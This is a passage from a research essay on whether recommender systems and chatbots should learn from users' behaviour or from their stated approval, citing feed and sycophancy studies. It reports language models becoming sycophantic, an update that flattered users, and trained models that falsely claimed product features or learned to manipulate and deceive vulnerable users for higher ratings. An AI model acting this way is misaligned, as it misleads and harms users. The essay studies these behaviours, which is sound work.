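Suppose each post appeals to her impulsive self with probability p. Once she has caught up, she continues with probability p after each post, so she sees an average of p/(1 − p) extra posts.

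| What the feed offers | Average posts seen | Net value to the forward-looking self |
|---|---|---|
| 10 posts from friends, p = 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 posts from friends, p = 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 10 posts from friends, p = 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 10 posts from friends, p = 0.95 | 29 | −9 |
| 19 posts from friends, p = 0 | 19 | 19 |

Nora sees 19 posts in both the third row and the last, but the feed in the last row is worth 19 times as much to her. A company that measured only the number of posts seen could not tell the two feeds apart. More engagement is good for her if it comes from more posts by friends, but bad if it comes from more temptation. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan conclude more generally that whether users benefit from a rise in engagement depends on which changes to the content produced it.

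Their model also predicts that engagement can rise steadily and then collapse. If Nora foresees how long she will stay, she stops opening the app once p passes 10/11, or about 0.91, because a visit would then leave her worse off. A company that raised p in small steps would see her average visit grow from 10 posts to 20, and each step would look like a success until she stopped opening the app.

These conclusions assume that the impulsive self's enjoyment has no value. If each extra post gave Nora pleasure worth 1, that pleasure would make up for the time the post took, and the longer visits would do her no harm. The Twitter results are what we would expect from the model if the algorithm's tweets were more tempting but not more valuable. They don't confirm the model, because nobody measured or changed how impulsive the users were.

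### Hasty choices and in-group bias

If impulsiveness causes the gap, a learner trained on hastier behaviour should depart further from people's considered preferences. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, tested this for in-group bias, the tendency to favour people like oneself. They model the probability that someone engages with a post worth u to them as

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u(1 - bg)}}$$

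Here g is 1 if the post comes from another group and 0 if it comes from the person's own, and b is the strength of the bias, which is greater when people act quickly. For a post worth 2, the probability is 88 per cent if it comes from the person's own group. If it comes from another group, the probability is 86 per cent when b is 0.1 and 73 per cent when b is 0.5. A post worth only 1.2 from the person's own group has a probability of 77 per cent. An algorithm that ranks posts by engagement would therefore put it above the better post from the other group when b is 0.5, but below it when b is 0.1.

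In the first of two experiments, 981 Americans each chose four films from a list of recommendations. The researchers had randomly attached names to the recommendations that suggested the recommender's race and gender, so the films were equally good on average whatever the recommender's apparent race or gender. They told some participants that they had only five minutes and showed them a clock counting down in milliseconds. They told others that they had fifteen minutes and that this was plenty. The second experiment repeated this with 753 white men.

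The team then trained one algorithm on the rushed choices and another of the same design on the unhurried ones, and had both rank films for the same new users. The table shows how much more often people chose a film if someone from their own group recommended it, and how many places higher the algorithms ranked such films.

| | People, unhurried | People, rushed | Algorithm, unhurried data | Algorithm, rushed data |
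|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 1.4 points | 3.1 points | about 1 place | 2.7 places |
| Second experiment | 0.8 points | 0.5 points | 1.9 places | 3.3 places |

The first experiment supports the theory. In the second, neither figure for people differs significantly from zero, and rushing doesn't seem to have made them more biased. Yet the algorithm trained on rushed choices showed more bias. Agan and colleagues point out that an algorithm averages over much of the random variation in individual choices, and that ranking can turn small differences in predicted clicks into larger differences in position. This explains how an algorithm can show a bias too small to detect in the choices, but not why the rushed data produced more of it. Training several algorithms on different halves of the same data would show how much their rankings vary by chance.

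Both algorithms learned from action data, so this is not a comparison of actions with approval. But unlike in the driving and lottery experiments, the researchers tried to change the strength of one bias and then measured the effect on the learned policy.

To see whether the same thing happens on a real platform, the team asked 662 American Facebook users to share their screens and rate the posts by people among the first 60 items in their News Feed, from "can skip" to "definitely want to". Facebook ranked posts by friends of the user's own race 1.19 places higher than equally rated posts by other friends. The users' ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups. Among 200 users in India, Facebook ranked posts by friends of the same religion, Hindu or Muslim, 1.11 places higher.

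The researchers found no such bias in People You May Know, Facebook's list of suggested friends. In a separate survey, users said they thought more carefully about adding friends than about reacting to posts, which fits the theory. But the two algorithms differ in many other ways, and the researchers asked different questions about each. For suggested friends, they asked how familiar the person was, which is a weaker measure of preference than whether the user wanted to see a post. The Facebook results are therefore stronger evidence of a gap between ranking and approval than that haste caused it.

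On Facebook, ranking posts by people's ratings would raise those by friends of another race or religion, but on Twitter it removed tweets by political opponents. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own race or religion automatically but favour their own political side deliberately as well. If so, engagement exaggerates people's preference for their own race or religion, while their judgements show their preference for their own political side.

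Another possible explanation is that the posts differ in content. A friend of another race may be posting about dinner, whereas a political opponent's tweet contains an opinion that the reader rejects. People may also be willing to admit that they don't want to hear from the other party, but unwilling to admit the same about another race. Agan and colleagues doubt that this affected their results, because participants didn't know the study was about race. Of the 50 participants asked to guess its purpose, none mentioned race. Whichever explanation is right, a learner can't assume that approval reduces every kind of in-group bias.

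### Curiosity, disagreement and the platform's weights

Engagement can also differ from approval when nobody has acted impulsively. Nora may watch a video of a plane landing without wheels because she wants to know whether it crashes. Once she has found out, she may not want more videos of planes, and would say so if asked. Watching the video was a reasonable choice, but the algorithm would be wrong to infer a lasting interest in planes from it.

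Disagreement has a similar effect. If Nora corrects a false claim about vaccines, she may approve of having replied and still want to see fewer such claims. Her action matches her judgement of it, so this isn't the kind of divergence Martin described. But an algorithm that treats her reply as a request for more of them will still give her a feed she doesn't want.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied this problem on X, formerly Twitter, in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. In September and October 2024, 715 American users ranked their own values using a standard psychological list of 19, including tradition, achievement and caring. A language model identified which of these values each post in their feeds expressed. The researchers then measured which values made X's algorithm more likely to promote a post from accounts the user followed.

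The table gives the average correlation between people's ranking of the values and the order in which the algorithm or their engagement favoured them. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, and −1 means they are opposite.

| What people's values were compared with | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
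| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

The posts available from the accounts people followed matched their values fairly well (a correlation of 0.30), with no difference between Democrats and Republicans. The mismatch appeared when the algorithm selected from those posts. A replication again found a negative correlation for Democrats (−0.20), but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.04).

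*Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The figures for individual users don't support that broad claim, since likes and reposts mostly went to posts that matched people's values. Replies were the exception, but made up only 6.8 per cent of engagement.

Epstein and colleagues think replies mattered because X had weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that Nora will like a friend's holiday photo and a 0.1 per cent chance that she will reply to it. For an infuriating post, the chances are 2 per cent and 1 per cent. If replies and likes count equally, the photo scores 0.101 and the infuriating post 0.03. If a reply counts 27 times as much, the photo scores 0.127 and the infuriating post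 0.29, so the infuriating post comes first even though Nora's behaviour is the same.

This explanation is plausible, but it is based on few replies. The team recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, so if 6.8 per cent of these were replies, there were only about 65 across both parties. The correlation for Democrats' replies was −0.07, compared with −0.23 for the posts that the algorithm promoted to them. If the feed had simply favoured what they replied to, we would expect a smaller mismatch. Engagement by other X users, which matched Republicans' values better than Democrats', may explain some of the remaining mismatch.

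The researchers call for an experiment to test whether replies cause the mismatch. Epstein told 404 Media (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026) that the reason for the party difference is unclear. X may have more right-wing content overall, or Democrats may be more inclined to reply to posts they dislike. After the study came out, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, confirmed that the algorithm had once favoured replies. Bier wrote that angry replies had led people to see more infuriating posts, and that X had recently reduced the problem about tenfold by boosting the reply prediction for friends' posts. If that figure is right, much of the problem came from how X interpreted replies, since X reduced it without asking users to behave differently.

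The study also measured people's general values rather than their approval of particular posts. Someone who ranks caring highest among their values may want to read about cruelty so they can do something about it. A negative correlation therefore doesn't prove that people disapproved of what the algorithm showed them. The Twitter study provides better evidence on that point because participants answered questions about each tweet.

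A feed may also change the people it learns from. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and shifted people's political opinions in a conservative direction. Earlier experiments on Meta's platforms had found no political effects from switching the algorithm off, so the effect may depend on the platform. Martin's argument assumes that preferences stay the same, so where a feed changes them, a researcher who compares last month's clicks with this month's ratings could mistake a change of opinion for a bias.

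### Feeds built from what people say they want

Platforms already include some survey answers in their rankings, but engagement still dominates. Two research teams have built feeds that rank posts by stated preference instead. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let people choose how much weight their feed gives to each of 19 values. A language model scores each post for the values it expresses, and the system ranks posts by combining these scores with the person's weights.

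They tested this on people's own Twitter feeds. In one experiment, with 141 people, the weights came from a questionnaire about personal values. In the other, with 250, people set the weights directly and watched the feed change. Participants then saw the new feed and the original side by side, without labels, and had to pick the one that reflected their values. They could tell the two apart, though this became harder as they adjusted more values at once.

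Across 188 of these feeds, the new order had an average Kendall's τ of 0.06 with the original. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of posts that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.06 means that the rankings put 47 per cent of pairs in opposite orders. This is a large policy disagreement, but shuffling the posts at random would reverse about 50 per cent. The result suggests that engagement gives almost no information about how a feed based on people's chosen values would order the posts. If engagement favoured the opposite of what people value, τ would be strongly negative.

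People can also recognise their values in a feed without wanting to use it. Someone might give humility a high weight, correctly identify the feed ranked for it, and find that feed dull. A comparison of the two kinds of feed needs to measure how people respond after using them.

For *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) ran a pre-registered experiment with 6,488 people. They built recommendation systems that tailored suggestions in real time to either a person's actual preferences or what the person would ideally want. Targeting ideal preferences led to somewhat fewer clicks, but people felt better off, were more inclined to consider their time well spent, and were willing to pay more for the service.

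Of the studies of feeds and recommenders here, this one gives the strongest evidence that which preference a system targets changes what users experience. In the Twitter study, the feed built from people's answers was certain to do well when judged by those same answers. Here people judged the service after using it, so the recommendations could have disappointed them. However, each system did better by the standard closest to its own target, much as the lottery agent given people's choices did when the researchers scored it on later choices. People might also call their time well spent because they had read something that sounded worthy.

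The extra clicks on recommendations that matched actual preferences could come from impulsiveness, but just as easily from curiosity or from people wanting a break from pursuing their ideals. It would help to separate these explanations if people chose some recommendations for immediate use and others for the following week, as in the snack experiment.

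## Language models trained on what users do and on what users rate highly

Like feeds, chatbots learn from both kinds of data, but developers usually use them in separate stages. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the stages for ChatGPT. The company takes a base model, which has learned to predict text, and trains it to imitate ideal answers written by people or existing models. It then trains the model with reinforcement learning, using scores from several reward signals.

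The stages don't line up neatly with action and approval data.

| Training data | Kind of data | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Books, posts and messages that people wrote for other readers | Action | The writers weren't answering a chatbot user |
| Ideal answers that people wrote for training | Between the two | The writers show what they approve of |
| A user's edits to a draft | Action | An edit also corrects the model |
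| Follow-up messages | Action | Many contain a judgement |
| Continued use | Action | Habit can also explain it |
| Thumbs up or down, and choices between two answers | Approval | Few users give ratings |

Ideal answers resemble the teaching demonstrations in the paperclip example, because their writers want to influence a machine. A model that imitates these answers is therefore only partly an action learner.

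Follow-up messages can also be both actions and judgements, as when a programmer thanks a coding assistant for fixing an error. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains models on follow-ups instead of curated ratings. A follow-up unrelated to the previous answer, such as a sudden question about arithmetic, has almost no effect on the training. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that using the content of follow-ups, as well as whether they were positive or negative, helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

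### Imitating answers and learning from comparisons

Suppose 10 per cent of human-written answers agree with a user's mistaken claim. A model that imitates them perfectly will also agree 10 per cent of the time. Now suppose raters compare an answer that agrees with one that corrects the user, and prefer the one that agrees 55 per cent of the time. A reward model fitted to their choices will score the agreeing answer higher by ln(55/45), or about 0.2. A chatbot that always gives the higher-scoring answer will agree every time. Training on comparisons can therefore turn a slight preference among raters into something the chatbot always does, unless other reward signals outweigh it.

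Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five chatbots for sycophancy, their term for a model seeking human approval in unwanted ways. When a user questioned its answers, Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. The chatbots also praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it, and often repeated a user's error about who wrote a poem.

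The team then measured sycophancy during the reinforcement learning of a later model, Claude 2. Sycophancy was present at the start, so the earlier stages, which rely on imitation, probably contributed. Biased praise and repeated errors both increased as training went on. This fits the example, but it isn't a fair comparison of the two signals, because the stages used different data and algorithms and some of the reward came from AI judgements.

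### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI attributes the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes user ratings probably amplified the shift, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI explained more simply that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

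Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, although none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and the company decided to trust them.

This is good evidence that approval data can mislead a developer, but weaker evidence about how much the thumbs ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. Trials of this kind track usage patterns as well as ratings, so having some action data didn't prevent the mistake.

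Training on ratings can produce a flattering model in three ways. Raters may be biased, and prefer agreement even when they know it is undeserved. They may lack information, and think the flattering answer is correct. Or their judgements may be sound, but the model learns to give answers that score highly only because of errors in the reward model. Martin's argument concerns the first case. Better-informed raters would solve the second, and a better reward model would solve the third.

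### How strongly people favour agreement

To see whether human judgements encourage sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public data set from Anthropic. A language model labelled how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose. But no single feature changed the probability that people would choose an answer by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

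Some of that agreement may have been justified, since a chatbot should agree with a user who is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model grade how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table compares the answers people preferred with the alternatives.

| Data set | Who judged | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
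|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers imagining that they had written the request | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, people preferred the more agreeable answer about 59 per cent of the time in the first two data sets and 52 per cent in the third. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. For valid factual claims, for example, more agreeable answers had an advantage of about 14 percentage points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena.

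Results for invalid claims about moral or personal matters were much less consistent. More agreeable answers had an advantage of 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, and a disadvantage of 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters often judge answers to their own questions, so its high figure may reflect a bias towards answers that take their side. But the questions and answers also differ between the data sets, and either could explain the gap.

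*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments with 2,405 people. The experiments compared answers that endorsed a person's behaviour in a dispute with answers that disapproved of it. Some participants imagined being in a dispute in which users of an online forum had judged their side to be in the wrong. Others discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Participants rated the quality of the endorsing answers 9 to 15 per cent higher. These answers also left them more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

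The experiments had no neutral condition, so people may have disliked disapproval more than they liked flattery. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) supports this interpretation. Participants rated their satisfaction with an ordinary chatbot at an average of 4.41 out of 5, and with an "objective" version at 3.76. Two sycophantic versions also scored higher than the objective one, but neither averaged higher than the ordinary chatbot.

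More flattery can even lower ratings. For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran an experiment in which 1,500 people discussed decisions about money, fairness and other matters with a chatbot. The ordinary version was already sycophantic: it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's initial leaning. In a more sycophantic version, the difference was 59 points, and people found that version less useful and less enjoyable. The researchers suggest that existing chatbots may already offer about as much validation as people want.

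The experiments are compatible with each other if approval rises with agreement up to a point and then levels off or falls. They show that people do not always reward more flattery, but also that people can approve more of a chatbot that gives worse advice.

### Biased raters and uninformed raters

None of these studies isolates the effect of rater bias. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the participants who imagined a dispute didn't know the forum's verdict, so they may have sincerely believed the answer that took their side. Answers that took the participant's side were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which would have helped participants judge the answers.

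Sharma and colleagues showed crowdworkers pairs of answers to users who held one of 266 misconceptions. One answer convincingly agreed with the user, while the other corrected the user and explained why. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. Flattery is unlikely to explain their mistakes, because they were judging answers to somebody else. They also couldn't look anything up, so the mistakes probably came from missing knowledge.

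To isolate bias, a researcher could show raters convincing evidence of the right answer and check that they accept it. Each rater would then compare an answer that corrects a mistaken claim with one that endorses it. Half of the raters would see a claim they had made themselves, and the rest would see a stranger's. If informed raters favoured the endorsement mainly when the claim was their own, missing information would be a poor explanation for their preference.

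### Feedback before and after the outcome

The best evidence on missing information comes from *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), in which Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) varied when a rater gives feedback. In their main example, a customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and has to ask a chatbot which products have it. The customer rates the conversation either immediately or after finding out whether the product meets the requirement.

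Let U(s) be the value of the purchase to the customer if the facts are s. The two kinds of feedback then depend on

$$V_{\text{immediate}} = \sum_s b(s)U(s), \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \sum_s w(s)U(s)$$

Here b(s) is the probability the customer assigns to those facts after the conversation, and w(s) is their probability under a separate model of the world. The chatbot can change b by what it tells the customer, but it can't change w.

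Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to the customer, an unsuitable one −1 and buying nothing 0. None of the televisions has 8K resolution, but the chatbot claims that one does, and the customer is 90 per cent sure it does. The purchase then seems worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 but is really worth −1. If the chatbot tells the truth, the customer buys nothing and gets 0. Feedback therefore favours the lie if the customer gives it immediately, but not if the customer gives it after the outcome.

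Liang and colleagues trained one model on immediate feedback and another on feedback given after simulated outcomes, using a large language model as the simulated customer and judge. The model trained on immediate feedback learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Satisfaction with it rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell below zero. With the other model, satisfaction and real value both rose.

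Two hundred people then each shopped with help from one of the two models. Real value ranged from −1 for an unsuitable product to 1 for the cheapest suitable one.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average real value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

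(The regret rate comes from whether buyers chose to return the product, so it isn't the same as regret in the sense of value lost.)

Before people knew the outcome, they were about equally satisfied with both models, so a developer who relied on those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. Both models learned from approval data, so a difference in what the judge knew was enough to produce different policies. The experiment is limited because the judge in training was a language model, and real decisions are seldom as simple as choosing a product with one required feature. Real outcomes also involve luck, and someone may blame good advice for a bad result.

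Training on actions such as purchases would also have rewarded the false claim, because people bought products they believed were suitable. The returns were informative because people made them after learning the truth. In this case, whether people knew the outcome mattered more than whether the data recorded their actions or their judgments.

### Errors in the reward model

A learner can also become more flattering than its raters want. Suppose an answer's agreement with the user, a, ranges from 0 to 10, and people's average rating is 4 + 0.2a − 0.02a². Ratings peak at 4.5 when a is 5, and fall back to 4 when a is 10. If the training data contain only answers with an a of 0 or 4, a reward model that fits a straight line to the ratings will predict 5.2 for an a of 10. The chatbot will then agree with users as much as possible, although people would prefer an a of 5.

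Sharma and colleagues tested how well a reward model used to train Claude 2 could avoid sycophantic answers. A model told to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 answers to each misconception, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75 per cent of its picks were sycophantic, compared with about 25 per cent for a selector that picked a truthful answer whenever there was one. The reward model therefore often picked a sycophantic answer when a truthful one was available. Some of these failures may reflect mistakes by the people it learned from, so the test doesn't separate the third explanation from the other two.

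Flattery can also arise without biased human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model turn values such as supportiveness and empathy into grading criteria, then trained a small model on the resulting scores. The trained model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models trained on criteria that played down the same values. The effect is small, and they had chosen values that seemed likely to produce it.

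In other cases the learner exploits the people who give feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on ratings from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users for better ratings. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved well with everyone else. A reward model that predicted these ratings perfectly would still have rewarded the manipulation.

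The shopping results don't seem to depend on reward model errors either. The version that people tested was trained with direct preference optimisation, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model, and they rated it highly before they knew the outcome.

### Behaviour and ratings from the same people

The evidence is mixed on whether action data would correct any bias towards flattery in approval data. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose the one they most wanted to continue talking to. The sycophantic one received 54.6 per cent of the choices, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. People who chose it tended to report that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to cite useful advice as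 their reason.

Conlon and Schwardmann found that ratings and choices pointed in the same direction. People rated the more sycophantic chatbot lower and were somewhat less willing to use it again for a later decision, in a choice that could have real consequences (p < 0.10). By contrast, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* found that people were clearly less satisfied with the objective chatbot than with the ordinary one, but exchanged about as many messages with it (3.57, compared with 3.38 for the ordinary one). A learner that only counted messages would therefore have missed their dissatisfaction.

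Few people also give ratings at all. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a coding assistant for nine weeks. They rated only about 200 of some 36,000 turns (0.6 per cent), though the sentiment in their messages provided feedback on many more. If people mostly rate answers that delight or annoy them, an approval learner gets a distorted sample even when every rating is sincere.

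Behaviour can also help to predict approval. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) recorded people's mouse and eye movements as well as which answers they preferred. Reward models given only the text predicted these preferences about 55 per cent of the time, whatever their size. Mouse and eye movements were more informative than many other features, including which model had written the answer. This is a reason to collect both behaviour and stated preferences, but the experiment used stated preferences as the standard, so it can't show whether learning from behaviour would have led to a better policy.

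Lai, Buçinca and colleagues come closer to comparing the two in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026). They showed 50 people pairs of imaginary work emails and asked which email in each pair they would rather have AI help with. The emails varied in urgency, the effort a reply would take, the importance of the sender and whether the request was routine. Afterwards, the participants ranked these four factors by how much they mattered. On average they ranked urgency first, but it had no correlation with their choices, while effort had a correlation of 0.60.

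The researchers then predicted the choices with three sets of weights. Weights based on people's rankings were right 57.7 per cent of the time, equal weights 58.9 per cent and weights based on the choices 61.3 per cent. The choice-based weights had an advantage because the researchers derived them from the same 750 choices. Urgency and effort were also nearly tied in the rankings, with average positions of 2.06 and 2.18. With only 16 emails, an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation as high as about 0.5.

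Lai and colleagues conclude that designers should learn from behaviour instead of asking users. But the choices in their study were hypothetical, and ranking the reasons for a choice is different from approving of it. The gap may show that people have trouble describing their preferences, as they did when writing instructions about lotteries in *Should I State or Should I Show?* *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* found a similar gap within approval data. People's ratings of AI answers were related at least as strongly to length, formatting and refusals, which its survey hadn't mentioned, as to textual measures of the qualities it did ask about. Two ways of collecting approval data, asking people to judge particular answers and asking them what they value, can therefore teach a system different things.

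## Learning from actions and approval together

A designer who trains a system only on actions or only on approval accepts whatever biases that signal has. Martin hoped that a dual-channel learner, which receives both signals, could do better by learning from their disagreements. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that there are limits to what can be inferred from behaviour, and these limits affect how much such a learner can learn.

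### Why any preference fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, the rule that turns the reward into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's biases. An observer sees the policy π = p(R) and tries to work back to R and p. The theorem states that

$$\text{for every policy } \pi \text{ and reward function } R, \text{ there is a planner } p \text{ such that } p(R) = \pi$$

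The theorem can be proved in one line by letting p be the planner that produces π whatever the reward is. Suppose Nora always eats the chips. She may love them and choose well, hate them and choose as badly as possible, or have no preferences and eat by reflex. Each explanation predicts her behaviour perfectly. Watching her at more parties wouldn't show which is right, because the theorem already assumes the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

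Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that any policy for a system acting on her behalf has at least half of the largest possible regret under some reward function that fits her behaviour.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and find that some of the simplest explanations are absurd. One combines a reward of zero for everything with a planner that ignores rewards. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. Describing either one takes a program hardly longer than describing the behaviour itself, and no explanation can be much shorter than that, since it has to reproduce the behaviour.

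A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, it would have to explain why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. We also can't use simplicity to tell a realistic explanation from its opposite, because if we reverse all of Nora's preferences and have the planner reverse them back, her behaviour stays the same and the description is only slightly longer.

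The results about simplicity are less certain than the theorem. They depend on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the realistic explanation is the shortest, though that would build the answer into the language. Armstrong and Mindermann also use qualitative arguments to support the claim that realistic explanations are long, which they call a conjecture.

A learner therefore needs normative assumptions to choose between explanations that predict the same behaviour. These assumptions work like prior probabilities that no observation of behaviour can correct. One possible assumption is that people are sincere when they express regret. If Nora says she regrets eating the chips, a learner with this assumption will conclude that she prefers not to eat them. But she may just be apologising to her host for finishing the bowl. To allow for this, the learner needs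 further normative assumptions about when regret is sincere.

People often agree about who is being irrational, so they must share many normative assumptions, though not all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people's assessments of their own values changed with the order of the questions. They therefore warn against simply relying on a person's assessment of their own rationality. The warning applies to approval data too, because people's judgements of their own actions are similar assessments.

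### Why a second signal doesn't escape the theorem

Suppose the learner sees both Nora's actions, π<sub>A</sub>, and her judgements, π<sub>J</sub>. For any reward function R, we can choose one planner that always produces π<sub>A</sub> and another that always produces π<sub>J</sub>. R then fits both signals perfectly, so requiring them to share a reward function doesn't rule out any reward function. Reversing R and both planners also leaves the data unchanged, so the learner still can't tell whether Nora likes chips or hates them.

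This doesn't refute Martin, whose argument already includes the normative assumptions that Nora has the same preferences when she acts and when she judges, and that any difference between the two is bias. To use these assumptions, a learner also has to restrict how the planners can differ, for example by assuming that both use the noisy-choice formula and differ only in the weight they give to later consequences.

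### What the second signal adds

Return to the choice between cake and fruit. The learner knows that cake gives Nora 4 more immediate pleasure than fruit, and that λ is 1 for both signals. It doesn't know h, the later cost of the cake. Her log-odds for cake, the logarithm of the probability that she picks cake divided by the probability that she picks fruit, are

$$\log\frac{P(\text{cake})}{P(\text{fruit})} = 4 - \beta h$$

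Suppose her log-odds are 1.3 when she acts and −4.1 when she judges. Then

$$\beta_A h = 4 - 1.3 = 2.7, \qquad \beta_J h = 4 + 4.1 = 8.1$$

Dividing 2.7 by 8.1 gives β<sub>A</sub>/β<sub>J</sub> = 1/3, so Nora gives the later discomfort three times as much weight when she judges as when she acts. Action data alone could not have shown this. But the size of the discomfort, h, is still unknown, because doubling h and halving both values of β would predict the same data. More choices from this menu would only make the estimates of 2.7 and 8.1 more precise.

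If the learner assumes that approval is unbiased, so that β<sub>J</sub> = 1, it infers that h is 8.1. This is slightly below the true value of 9, because the true bias factor is 0.9 for approval and 0.3 for actions. The learner still concludes that cake is worth 4.1 less than fruit, and correctly serves fruit. If it had assumed instead that her actions were unbiased, it would have inferred that h is 2.7 and served cake.

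Suppose the true biases are 0.3 and 0.4. Her log-odds are then 1.3 and 0.4, which gives β<sub>J</sub>h = 3.6. A learner that assumes approval is unbiased infers that h is 3.6 and that cake is worth 0.4 more than fruit, so it serves cake, with a regret of 5. Her approval was less biased than her actions, and the learner moved its estimate of h in the right direction, from 2.7 to 3.6, but not far enough to change the dessert.

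The learner doesn't always need to know β<sub>J</sub> exactly. In the first case, it only needs to assume that β<sub>J</sub> is at most 1, because h is then at least 8.1 and fruit is better. In the second case, the same assumption implies only that h is at least 3.6, so either dessert could be better. In that case, the learner would serve fruit if it assumed any value of β<sub>J</sub> below 0.9.

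Even the ratio of the biases depends on the noise. If λ were 2 when Nora judges, log-odds of −4.1 would mean a difference in value of only −2.05. β<sub>J</sub>h would then be 6.05, and the ratio would be about 0.45 instead of a third.

Many other explanations fit the log-odds of 1.3 and −4.1 exactly. In each pair of numbers below, the first applies when Nora acts and the second when she judges.

| Explanation | Extra pleasure from cake | Later cost | β | Better dessert at the party |
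|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient when acting, slightly impatient when judging | 4 and 4 | 9 and 9 | 0.3 and 0.9 | Fruit |
| Very impatient in both | 4 and 4 | 27 and 27 | 0.1 and 0.3 | Fruit |
| Exaggerates the harm when judging | 4 and 4 | 2.7 and 2.7 | 1 and 3 | Cake |
| Hungrier when acting | 10.3 and 4.9 | 9 and 9 | 1 and 1 | Cake |
| Cares less about the discomfort when acting | 4 and 4 | 2.7 and 8.1 | 1 and 1 | Cake |

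The third explanation needs a β of 3, outside the usual range of 0 to 1. Excluding it means assuming that people never give later consequences too much weight, which the data can't confirm. In the last two explanations, Nora's preferences change between the signals and she has no bias.

### Methods that improve predictions of behaviour

Transport economists have combined the two signals since at least 1990, to predict what people will do. Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada, in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, give a clear version of the method. Each option has one utility in the action data and another in the survey:

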